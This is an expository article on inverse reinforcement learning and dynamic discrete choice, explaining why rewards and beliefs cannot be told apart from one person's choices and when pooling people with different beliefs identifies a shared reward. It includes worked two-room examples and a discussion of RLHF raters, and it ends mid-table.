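# Pooling data across people who share preferences but hold different beliefs about the world

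## How one person's choices mix wants with beliefs

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, start from a record of what someone did in each situation and look for a reward that would explain it. The reward is a set of numbers representing how much the person values each situation and action. Economists have done the same since the 1980s in a field called dynamic discrete choice, where the reward is called utility. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes large applications of each. Engineers at Google estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. A team of economists inferred what Danish households want from cars under one of the world's highest new-car taxes, then predicted the effects of a lower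 tax, although Denmark had hardly varied the tax before.

People act on what they expect as well as on what they want. A driver who avoids the motorway may dislike motorways, or may believe that this one is jammed. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives a cleaner example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two preferences (selfish and strongly fair) with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish. A selfish proposer can make the same offer as a fair one if they expect the other player to refuse stingy offers.

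People who share a reward but hold different beliefs will behave differently. Pooling combines their data to estimate the reward they share. Whether it helps depends on what cannot be determined from one person's choices.

### States, beliefs and soft-optimal choice

Both fields describe the chooser with a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state s, takes an action a and receives the reward r(s,a). The probability of each possible next state s' depends only on s and a, and these probabilities are the true dynamics. The person plans with a dynamics belief, T(s'|s,a), which may differ from the true dynamics. The person also discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward one step away by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

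Write V(s) for the total discounted value the person expects from state s onwards. The value of taking action a now is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where the sum runs over next states. A perfect optimiser would take the action with the highest Q every time. Real people are less consistent, so researchers usually assume a soft-optimal policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

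π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

where both sums run over all the actions b open in state s. The number λ sets the noise. As λ shrinks towards zero the person always picks the best action, and as it grows the choice approaches a random draw. V appears on both sides of these equations, but because γ is below 1 they have exactly one solution.

Dividing one choice probability by another and taking the log gives the log-odds of action a over action b, which equal (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/λ. We can therefore infer differences in Q between actions in the same state from a person's choices, but not how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from where the person thinks the action leads.

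Most work in inverse reinforcement learning uses the true dynamics for T. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead use the person's own internal model, so clumsy behaviour can be nearly optimal given what the person believes. They had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft down between two flags, and fitted the dynamics the players seemed to have in mind. The fitted dynamics explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did.

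Economists derive the same choice formula from different assumptions. They assume that the person always takes the best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees and the analyst does not. Machine learning researchers instead assume that the person gets a bonus for choosing randomly, measured by the entropy of the policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models coincide (for λ = 1). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, the probability that the person chooses action a is exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), and the average value of the chosen action, including its shock, is log Σ exp(Q(s,b)). A person who picks probabilities to maximise average Q plus entropy arrives at the same probabilities and the same maximum, so data on states and actions cannot distinguish the two models.

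Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading, because it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They concede that economists assume Gumbel-distributed shocks that are independent from one step to the next largely because this makes the computation manageable. What follows applies under either reading, as long as the formula holds.

### Two rooms

Suppose a person is in room A or room B and at each step chooses to stay or leave. The reward per step is 1 in room A and 0 in room B, whichever action the person takes. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Each action leads to its intended room with some probability and to the other room otherwise. Person 1 believes this probability is 0.9, and person 2 believes it is 0.7. A person's believed control is the believed chance of reaching the intended room minus the believed chance of reaching the other, which is 0.8 for person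 1 and 0.4 for person 2. Each person plans using their own belief, so the actual reliability of the actions does not affect the choice probabilities.

From either room, one action aims at A and the other aims at B, with the same believed chance of success. The same futures are therefore available from both rooms, so the rooms differ in value only by the 1 that a person in A collects now. This gives V(A) − V(B) = 1 for both people and for any belief of this kind.

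In room A, each person believes that staying rather than leaving raises their chance of being in A at the next step by the amount of control they think they have. Multiplying that increase by the value gap of 1 and the discount of 0.5 gives the log-odds of staying in A, which are 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 for person 1 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 for person 2. Person 1 therefore stays 59.9% of the time and person 2 stays 55.0%. In room B the signs reverse, so the log-odds of staying are −0.4 and −0.2. An observer who ignored beliefs would probably conclude that person 2 cares less about room A, although both people value it equally.

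### Every value function gives another reward

Now take the observer's side, and be generous. Suppose the observer knows person 1's choice probabilities exactly, and also knows γ, λ and the belief of 0.9. Only the reward is missing. Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging, with v for the value function, gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

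The observer knows the first term but not v(s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that whatever number we choose as v(s) for each state, a soft-optimal person with the reward r computed from the formula will behave exactly as observed.

To check this, we move the last term to the left-hand side, which gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The probabilities in each state add up to one, so λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ) = v(s). Therefore v is the value function for this reward, and the choice formula returns the observed π.

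Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities give only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since they sum to one in each state. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, had found the equivalent result in economics. The analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action. Exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data, and fixing different values yields a different set that fits equally well.

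In the two-room example, the free numbers are v(A) and v(B). Raising both by the same amount adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change behaviour, so only the gap between them matters. A gap of 1 gives back the original reward for being in room A, which we call the room reward.

If the gap is set to 0 instead, the two terms in v collapse into a constant, and the reward is the logarithm of the choice probability plus that constant. In room A the logarithms are −0.513 for staying and −0.913 for leaving. Adding 0.513 to every logarithm gives a reward of 0 for staying in A or leaving B, and −0.4 for leaving A or staying in B. We call this the action reward. Someone with this reward has no preference between the rooms. They mildly dislike leaving A and staying in B, but don't care where those acts lead. Person 1's behaviour fits this reward exactly as well as it fits the true one.

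Cao and colleagues call this the myopic reading and note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume it. This reading is always possible. Rawat and Rust note that using the logarithm of the policy as the reward fits any soft-optimal behaviour perfectly, and Magnac and Thesmar similarly observe that any model of a forward-looking person has an equivalent static model that predicts the same choices.

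Stranger rewards also fit person 1's choices. If room A's reward, averaged over the two actions, is d higher than room B's, then staying in A gives 0.4 × (1 − d) more reward than leaving it. With d = −1, person 1 finds room B better by 1, but gets 0.8 more from the act of staying in A than from leaving it. So even an observer with unlimited data who knows the belief exactly cannot tell which room person 1 prefers.

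### Why it matters which reward is right

We don't need to know which reward in the family is the true one to predict what person 1 will do next week in the same two rooms with the same belief, because every reward in the family leads to the same prediction. The same holds after some changes. If a landlord charged a fee for leaving a room and person 1's belief didn't change, all the rewards would predict the same response, because the terms in which they differ would still cancel.

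The room reward and the action reward lead to different choices once the belief or the dynamics change. Under the room reward, the log-odds of staying in A are half the believed control, while under the action reward they are 0.4 whatever the person believes.

| Believed chance that an action works | Believed control | Chance of staying in A under the room reward | Chance of staying in A under the action reward |
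|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 40.1% | 59.9% |

The last row is the most revealing. Suppose person 1 is badly wrong and the actions work only one time in ten, so that trying to leave usually keeps a person where they are. If an assistant knew this and acted for person 1 using the room reward, it would choose "leave" in room A and remain there nine times out of ten. If it used the action reward, it would choose "stay" and usually end up in room B. Both rewards fit person 1's past behaviour without error.

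Economists call this worry the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that rules of behaviour estimated under one government policy will shift when the policy does. Cao and colleagues cite it as their reason for seeking the actual reward rather than any reward that reproduces the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that, for soft-optimal behaviour, ambiguity about the reward does little harm in the environment where the data arose, but can be too great to guarantee good behaviour once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city driving without separating preferences from dynamics. The car may drive well in the city and fail on rural roads.

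### Settling the matter by assumption

An analyst can shrink the family of rewards by ruling some out beforehand, for example by assuming that rewards depend only on states, not on actions. In the two-room example, staying and leaving must then give the same reward within each room, so 0.4 × (1 − d) must be zero and d must be 1. With d fixed, data from Person 1 alone identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for this to work, which is roughly that actions must differ enough in where they lead. In this example, it fails only for someone whose believed control is zero. But the assumption has to be true. Many real actions have drawbacks of their own, and if leaving a room is a nuisance, an analyst who assumes otherwise will misestimate the rooms' rewards.

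Economists usually use an anchor, which means they take the reward of one reference action in each state as known, often as zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives this as an example of the extra restriction needed to identify the reward. Kang holds that the anchor only fixes the location of the reward and does not restrict the preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous".

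The two-room example supports Rawat and Rust's warning. Suppose an analyst sets the reward for leaving to zero in both rooms. The identity then gives rewards of about 0.286 for staying in A and −0.286 for staying in B, which again fit person 1 perfectly. But if person 1 came to believe that actions work one time in ten, these rewards would predict staying in A 54.3% of the time, when the true figure is 40.1%. The anchor is harmless for questions where every reward in the family gives the same answer, such as the landlord's fee, but for questions about changed beliefs it is a substantive claim about what leaving is worth.

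### When the observer does not know the belief

So far the observer has known what person 1 believes. In practice, the analyst usually assumes that person 1's beliefs match the true dynamics, which economists call rational expectations. Magnac and Thesmar state this openly and call it quite a strong assumption. Rawat and Rust find the same assumption hidden in methods that use observed transitions without specifying transition probabilities, because what happened is still taken to be what the person expected. Manski thinks the assumption is often extremely implausible, because ordinary people trying to learn the odds face the same shortage of data as the economists who study them, and those economists disagree among themselves.

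When a learner makes the wrong assumption about a person's beliefs, it infers the wrong reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The person favours moving left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that has the correct map, and assumes the person does too, can explain this preference only by a large reward for going left. Manski found a similar error in research on schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they do not care about the returns.

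An observer who knows a person's reward can also infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers set the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they inferred how servers think their choice of serve affects their chances. In the two-room example, an observer who knew the room reward could divide person 1's log-odds of 0.4 by 0.5 to get a believed control of 0.8. If the reward and the belief are both unknown, even assuming that only rooms matter no longer helps. Log-odds of 0.4 fit both a person with believed control of 0.8 for whom room A is worth 1 more than B and a person with believed control of 0.4 for whom it is worth 2 more.

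Everything above also assumes the soft-optimal formula. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that without some assumption about how a person plans, behaviour cannot reveal the reward, and that watching the person in many more tasks may not fix this. The ambiguity in v is milder, since new dynamics can reduce it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note that demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics are enough to resolve it.

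Person 2 may provide similar evidence without any change to the rooms. If the action reward were right for both people, person 2 would stay in A 59.9% of the time, as person 1 does. Person 2 instead stays 55.0% of the time, as the room reward predicts. Comparing two people with different beliefs might therefore show which reward is right, provided that they want the same things and the observer can find out what each believes.

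## Deciding what to treat as shared

Combining the choices of persons 1 and 2 helps identify the reward only if they have the same preferences over the rooms, and their choices cannot establish that they do. Lower believed control has the same effect on choices as a weaker preference. An analyst who assumes a common reward will therefore conclude that the two people hold different beliefs, while one who assumes a common belief will conclude that person 2 cares half as much about room A. Both conclusions fit the data perfectly, so the analyst has to use other information to decide what to treat as shared, such as who the people are, what goal they have and how they formed their expectations.

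### Five ways to combine people

The simplest choice is to pool everything, with one reward and one belief for the whole group. This is plausible for, say, operators who all follow one written procedure. The analyst can test this assumption by checking whether any two people in the same state choose each action equally often, as they should if it holds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between persons 1 and 2 at the 5% significance level, we would need about 1,600 choices from each of them in room A.

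Deciding what to treat as shared also takes a record of who made which choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when people must pick one of two options, anonymous answers reveal only the overall split. A 50–50 split may mean that every rater is guessing, or that half of them firmly hold each view. Asking the same raters twice separates these cases, though a rater who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, is exactly half the variance of the stable differences between raters. But a stable difference can come from either a belief or a preference, and repeating the question doesn't show which.

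At the other extreme, the analyst pools nothing and gives each person their own reward and belief. This makes no assumption about how people compare that could turn out to be false, but it leaves each person's reward and belief as ambiguous as if that person were the only one studied. It is also wasteful if the people do have something in common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) makes this criticism of methods that learn a separate reward for every expert.

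The assumption that people share a reward but differ in their beliefs is most credible when someone else has set the goal. A laboratory can pay all its participants by the same points, and the rules of a sport determine what counts as winning. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured how far college players' serves strayed from their intended targets, then calculated where each player should aim. The players named targets that were too aggressive, but in practice they aimed much closer to the best place. Because the rules fix the reward, an analyst can attribute such gaps to belief or skill, unless some players enjoy hitting aces for their own sake.

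Common instructions are weaker grounds for treating people's preferences as shared than a common payoff is. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train AI systems on people's ratings. They argue that people often read identical questions differently or make up an answer on the spot. In the data they studied, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The effect is large, but it doesn't show that differing interpretations caused the inconsistency.

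People sometimes share aims without anyone assigning them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses three debates about the risks of AI and finds that the speakers disagreed more about what will happen and how the world works than about which outcomes are desirable. The speakers were experts or close to it, so this may not hold for the public. People also tend to leave their values unstated, so the analysis may have missed some disagreements about values, although the researchers tried to recover unstated premises.

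The analyst can instead treat beliefs as shared and let rewards differ. This is credible when people have had the same training or long experience with quick feedback, because people who have watched the same thing happen hundreds of times should come to expect much the same. Rational expectations is the special case in which the shared belief is also true. Assuming a shared belief becomes doubtful when people have learned from different experiences, or when the same action works differently for different people. A tennis player with a wild serve and one with a steady serve should expect different results from aiming at the same target, even if both are perfectly informed.

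Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they train a robot on demonstrations from machines that move differently. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each demonstration by how good it is and whether the learner could carry it out, then give low-scoring demonstrations less weight. This produced better policies in four simulated environments and on a real robot. If the goal is to infer the reward, though, this weighting may discard useful evidence, because differences in what people expect from their actions might distinguish one candidate reward from another.

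Most real cases probably call for sharing some preferences and some beliefs. Commuters may agree about which roads exist but not about the traffic, and they may all value time but differ over tolls. The study of planning horizons, for example, uses one reward for all the experts and a separate discount factor for each. It also includes a warning that if the analyst gets the discount factors wrong, the set of rewards that fit may exclude the true one. Partial pooling is a looser form of sharing that draws each person's parameters from a common distribution.

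Partial sharing is credible when the analyst has a reason to treat some beliefs as shared and others as different, such as a briefing that covered the roads but not the traffic. An analyst who keeps changing which beliefs are shared until the estimates look sensible is using the data to choose an assumption that the data can't test.

### What pooling everything does

Suppose half the data come from person 1 and half from person 2, and the analyst fits a single reward and a single belief. The pooled frequency of staying in room A is 57.4%, or log-odds of 0.30. If the actions really work nine times in ten and the analyst assumes everyone knows it, the analyst divides 0.30 by 0.5 × 0.8 and estimates that room A is worth 0.75 more than room B, whereas both people put the difference at 1.

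Whether adding people improves the estimate depends on how their errors are distributed. If half of a large group believe that the actions always work and the other half believe that they work 80% of the time, their errors average to zero and the pooled estimate is 0.998. If everyone believes that the actions work 70% of the time, the estimate is 0.5, however many people the analyst adds. Even errors that average to zero cancel only approximately, because choice probabilities aren't linear in log-odds. If room A were worth 10 more than room B, the same mix of beliefs as in the first group would give an estimate of 9.0.

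A well-known result supports pooling, but it concerns people who differ in what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) models a reward as a weighted sum of features of the state and action. Each teacher's weights are a single true set plus independent random noise, and each teacher behaves optimally for their own weights. The benchmark is the uniform mixture, a policy that picks one teacher at random and copies them throughout. With enough teachers and long enough records, any method that reproduces the average feature totals in the pooled data does about as well as this mixture. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a standard method of this kind.

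They prove that the mixture itself is nearly optimal under the true reward. If the noise in each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to mσ. In a simulation with 50 teachers steering a boat around a grid, the mixture's total reward was 14.27 at σ = 0.5 and 9.84 at σ = 1.

A mixture of imperfect policies is itself imperfect, so the teachers' errors don't cancel out, and the shortfall need not shrink as the number of teachers grows. A cleverer method can't always do better either. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem with one state and three actions in which exactly a third of the teachers choose each action. Three different sets of true weights produce this same split, and each makes a different action best, so no algorithm can beat the mixture in all three cases. In some easier one-state problems, Noothigattu and colleagues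 did beat it by modelling how the noise turns true weights into choices. With 500 simulated teachers, they could recover the best action even where other actions were more popular.

The proof relies on small noise causing only a limited loss. When policies are scored with one teacher's own weights, that teacher's policy is at least as good as the policy that is best under the true weights, because the teacher optimised for that score. Any loss under the true weights must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues show that this loss is at most 2m/(1−γ) times the root-mean-square noise in that teacher's weights.

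This reasoning fails for a teacher with a false belief about the dynamics. Such a teacher's policy is the best one in the world they imagine, but it may be poor in the real world even by their own weights. Suppose everyone values room A at exactly 1 more than room B, so there is no noise in the weights and the bound on the loss is zero. Suppose everyone also believes that actions work one time in ten, when they really work nine times in ten. Every optimal teacher will choose "leave" in room A and "stay" in room B, and will spend nine steps in ten in the room they like less. The mixture does the same. If the teachers are soft-optimal instead, their log-odds of staying in A are −0.4, and an analyst who assumes that they know the true dynamics will infer that room A is worth 1 *less* than room B, with more confidence as teachers are added.

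Treating the false belief as noise in the reward doesn't give a useful bound on the loss. The teachers behave as if they had correct beliefs and valued room A at −1, so the noise is −2 for each of them. The theorem still applies, since it doesn't require the noise to average zero, but the bound comes to 8, and the most anyone can earn in the two rooms is 2.

An alternative to averaging is to rule out rewards one person at a time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the analyst state how far each person might fall short of optimal behaviour, then keep only the rewards under which everyone is within their limit. Each new person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues also prove that, on some data, their method's error can be arbitrarily small while pooled maximum entropy estimates keep a fixed error.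 If the limits are wide enough, they can cover mistakes from any source, including false beliefs. But they don't help much when everyone makes the same mistake. In the two rooms, limits wide enough to keep the true reward also keep the reversed one, under which the teachers' behaviour is optimal.

### Pooled ratings

RLHF developers have commonly pooled everything. They typically ask many raters which of two outputs they prefer, then fit a single reward on the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one output equal the difference in reward. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when raters differ in ways the data don't record ("hidden context"), the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. This result assumes unlimited data with all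 pairs compared equally often.

One example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the fitted reward favours leaving the grant out, although the few who need it lose a great deal. The fitted reward ranks options by average utility if the unrecorded differences between users are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. In general, though, no method can recover even that ranking from comparisons that leave those differences out.

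Differences in belief will often violate that condition, because they tend to affect some options and not others. Suppose 100 raters all want a self-driving car to arrive soon and without an accident. Seventy think the car can handle a fast route, so they score that route 1 point higher than the cautious one. Thirty think it can't, so they score the fast route 10 points lower. The fast route wins 70% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although on average the raters score it 2.3 points lower.

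The average is also the wrong target in this case. An average of different tastes is at least a compromise, but whether the car can handle the route is a question of fact, and all 100 raters would presumably agree if they knew the answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) draws a related distinction between ratings as evidence about a fact and ratings as evidence about what a community believes or prefers. Raters need some relevant knowledge to provide evidence about a fact, but it may be enough for them to be representative when the ratings are evidence about a community.

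Raters' factual beliefs seem to affect their ratings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a self-driving car by comparing pairs of videos, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one randomly chosen group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after quality checks, analysed 46 in each group.

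People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. The group that watched nothing didn't differ reliably from either of the others.

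Random assignment should make the groups want the same things on average, so this is a fairly clean case of a shared reward with different beliefs. But watching a crash may make people care more about safety as well as expect less of the car. The participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed how well they thought the car could drive, but that doesn't rule out a change in what they wanted.

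Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters who all make the same mistake. The raters had the same reward and the same belief about how often an agent takes a random step. When the agent never took random steps, training on answers from raters who believed this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.49 when the raters expected a random step a tenth of the time. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the agent took random steps a tenth of the time and did better with raters who expected none.

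Researchers can detect when a pooled reward is missing something. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of utilities for each output instead of a single number, then compute the share of the total variation that comes from differences between outputs. With one version of their method, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 when they combined the two sets without recording which was which. Differing beliefs should also lower the share, so we can't tell from a low value whether to give raters separate rewards or separate beliefs.

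The usual remedy is separate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, discusses whether the goal should be an average, subgroup, personalised or robust reward, and describes several recent personalised models. In such a model, a rater who doubts the car's driving ability may get a personal reward that penalises speed. That penalty would remain after the car improved and the rater stopped worrying.

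*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead proposes modelling the rater's beliefs. If a rater approves because they think a robot has grasped a ball, when it is only in front of the ball, the learner should count the approval in favour of grasping. The proposal is so far theoretical, and the reward may remain partly ambiguous even when the rater's beliefs are known.

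### Counting equations and unknowns

An analyst can rule out many of these models before fitting them by counting their unknowns. Suppose there are n states, k actions and N people, and the analyst knows γ, λ and every choice probability exactly. As before, each person gives n(k−1) independent choice probabilities. A shared reward has nk−1 unknowns, leaving out the constant that never affects behaviour. An unrestricted belief has nk(n−1) unknowns per person, because each of the nk state-action pairs has n next-state probabilities that sum to one.

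If the reward is shared and beliefs are unrestricted, each added person brings n(k−1) equations and nk(n−1) new unknowns. With two or more states, the new unknowns always outnumber the new equations, so adding people increases the shortfall. For n = 10 and k = 4, one person supplies 30 equations for 399 unknowns, a shortfall of 369, and each further person adds 330 to it. Rawat and Rust give a similar count for a single person, which would be 431 unknowns here. Their count differs because they include the discount factor, count rewards as if an anchor had fixed one in each state, and count all n next-state probabilities even though one follows from the rest.

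The analyst therefore has to restrict the beliefs. If d parameters describe each person's belief (in the two-room example, d is 1), the equations are at least as many as the unknowns when

N ≥ (nk−1) / (n(k−1) − d),

provided that d is less than n(k−1). Each person's data must first cover their own d parameters, and only what remains can go towards the reward. With n = 10 and k = 4, five belief parameters leave 25 numbers per person, and two people are enough for the 39 unknown rewards. With 25 belief parameters only 5 numbers remain, and it takes eight people. An unrestricted belief has d = 360, so no number of people is enough.

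The reverse model has one unrestricted belief shared by everyone and a separate reward for each person. The same reasoning applies, but the shared part has 360 unknowns instead of 39. The count requires 15 people if each reward has 5 parameters, or 12 if the rewards are known.

| Parameters particular to each person | People needed if they share an unrestricted reward | People needed if they share an unrestricted belief |
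|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 |
| 25 | 8 | 72 |
| 29 | 39 | 360 |
| 30 or more | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Rewards that depend only on the state have 9 parameters per person here, so recovering them along with an unrestricted shared belief would take 18 people. Fully unrestricted rewards have 39 parameters per person, but each person supplies only 30 numbers, so pooling more people never makes it possible to recover both. In practice, an analyst who treats the belief as shared usually also assumes that it is true. This removes all 360 unknowns in the belief, but 30 numbers are still too few to determine each person's 39 rewards.

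For models that share parts of each, we find the number of people needed by dividing the number of shared unknowns by n(k−1) − p, where p is the number of each person's own unknowns. If people share a reward and an unrestricted belief but each have five parameters of their own, we need 16 people by this count. An unknown noise level λ for each person adds one to p, which would raise the requirement in the table from eight people to ten.

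A model must pass these counts for all its parameters to be identified, but passing isn't enough if some of its equations repeat others. For example, twelve people with the same belief and the same known reward behave identically, so together they supply 30 different numbers, not 360. When people's beliefs are known, the rank condition tests whether the equations differ enough.

The two-room example shows that a model can pass the count and still fail. With two states, two actions and one belief parameter per person, the formula requires N ≥ 3. But a person's belief has equal and opposite effects on the log-odds of staying in A and the log-odds of staying in B, so the two log-odds add up to the same total for everyone with the same reward. The first person therefore supplies two numbers for four unknowns, and each additional person supplies only one new number and adds one unknown belief.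 The analyst remains two equations short however many people are added.

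## When beliefs are known: testing whether the reward can be recovered

The equations for the two rooms can't determine the reward because each new person adds an unknown belief along with their choices. If the analyst already knows what persons 1 and 2 believe, their choices are enough. In a larger problem, whether the reward can be recovered depends on how people's beliefs differ. Cao and colleagues found the underlying condition, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an exact test that a computer can run.

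### Equating two people's rewards

The test starts from the identity for a single person,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

We write it once for each person, with that person's own policy, dynamics and value function. Both versions give the same reward, so their right-hand sides must be equal. Rearranging gives

[v₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

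The only unknowns are the two value functions, which have n numbers each. Each state and action gives one linear equation, so there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Once the analyst has either value function, the identity gives the reward.

The most we can hope for is the reward up to a constant, since adding one to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

Cao and colleagues ask what else could go undetected. Suppose two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

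w₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s')

for every state and action. Adding w₁ to the first person's values and w₂ to the second's then changes the reward by the same amount for both, and neither person's behaviour changes. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems *value-distinguishing* if this equation can hold only when w₁ or w₂ is constant across states. In that case, they prove, either no reward fits both people or exactly one does, up to a constant.

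This definition is awkward to check, because it covers every possible pair of functions. Rolland and colleagues put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix instead. For each action a, let T₁ₐ be the table of the first person's transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let I be the identity matrix. The matrix for the test has one block of rows per action:

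[ I − γT₁ₐ  |  I − γT₂ₐ ]

The matrix has nk rows and 2n columns. Its rank, the maximum number of linearly independent columns, is at most 2n − 1, because a constant added to the reward can't be detected. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the rank is exactly 2n − 1. The sign of the second half doesn't affect the rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that this rank condition is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition. If the two people have different discount factors, each person's block uses that person's discount factor.

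The matrix does not contain the choice probabilities, so an analyst who knows both sets of dynamics can run the test before observing any choices.

In simulations, two sufficiently different experts were easy to find. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, the required value (2 × 18 − 1). They also used a grid of 100 squares in which an agent tries to move up, down, left or right, but with some probability lands on a random neighbouring square instead. That probability was 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other, which was enough of a difference to recover a reward that depended on both the square and the direction of movement. The experts were computed policies rather than people, and the analyst was given those policies exactly, so the simulations test the algebra but not how much data the method needs.

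### Beliefs in place of environments

Both papers describe experts who act in different environments, and Rolland and colleagues list the need for sufficiently different environments as a limitation. Cao and colleagues estimate the dynamics by counting what happened after each action. They come closest to the case of differing beliefs in a theorem about two agents who "disagree" on the dynamics, but they don't develop the idea.

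In the single-person identity, T is the dynamics belief the person plans with. The true dynamics affect only which states the person visits, and so how much data the analyst gets about each. If we replace each expert's environment with that person's dynamics belief, every line of the proof still holds. Two people in the same building, with the same doors but different beliefs about them, can therefore be treated as two experts in different environments.

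This requires people to plan soft-optimally with the beliefs the analyst attributes to them, and the analyst has to know each person's noise level λ. If λ is unknown but the same for everyone, the analyst can recover the reward only in unknown units. Beliefs also have to stay fixed while the analyst collects the data. If someone is still learning, their choices come from a mix of policies, and if they expect to learn, they may try an action just to see what it does, which the soft-optimal formula doesn't allow for.

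The test still applies to some departures from that formula. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition is the same if we replace the entropy bonus with any other strongly convex regulariser, although the estimated reward will differ. The test doesn't extend to people who always take the best action, or who do so apart from occasional random slips, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much.

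### Solving the two rooms

Persons 1 and 2 believe that actions work 90% and 70% of the time. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, their four equations have these coefficients:

| Room and action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.65 | 0.15 | −0.085 |
| A, leave | 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.35 | 0.115 |
| B, stay | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.65 | 0.115 |
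| B, leave | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.085 |
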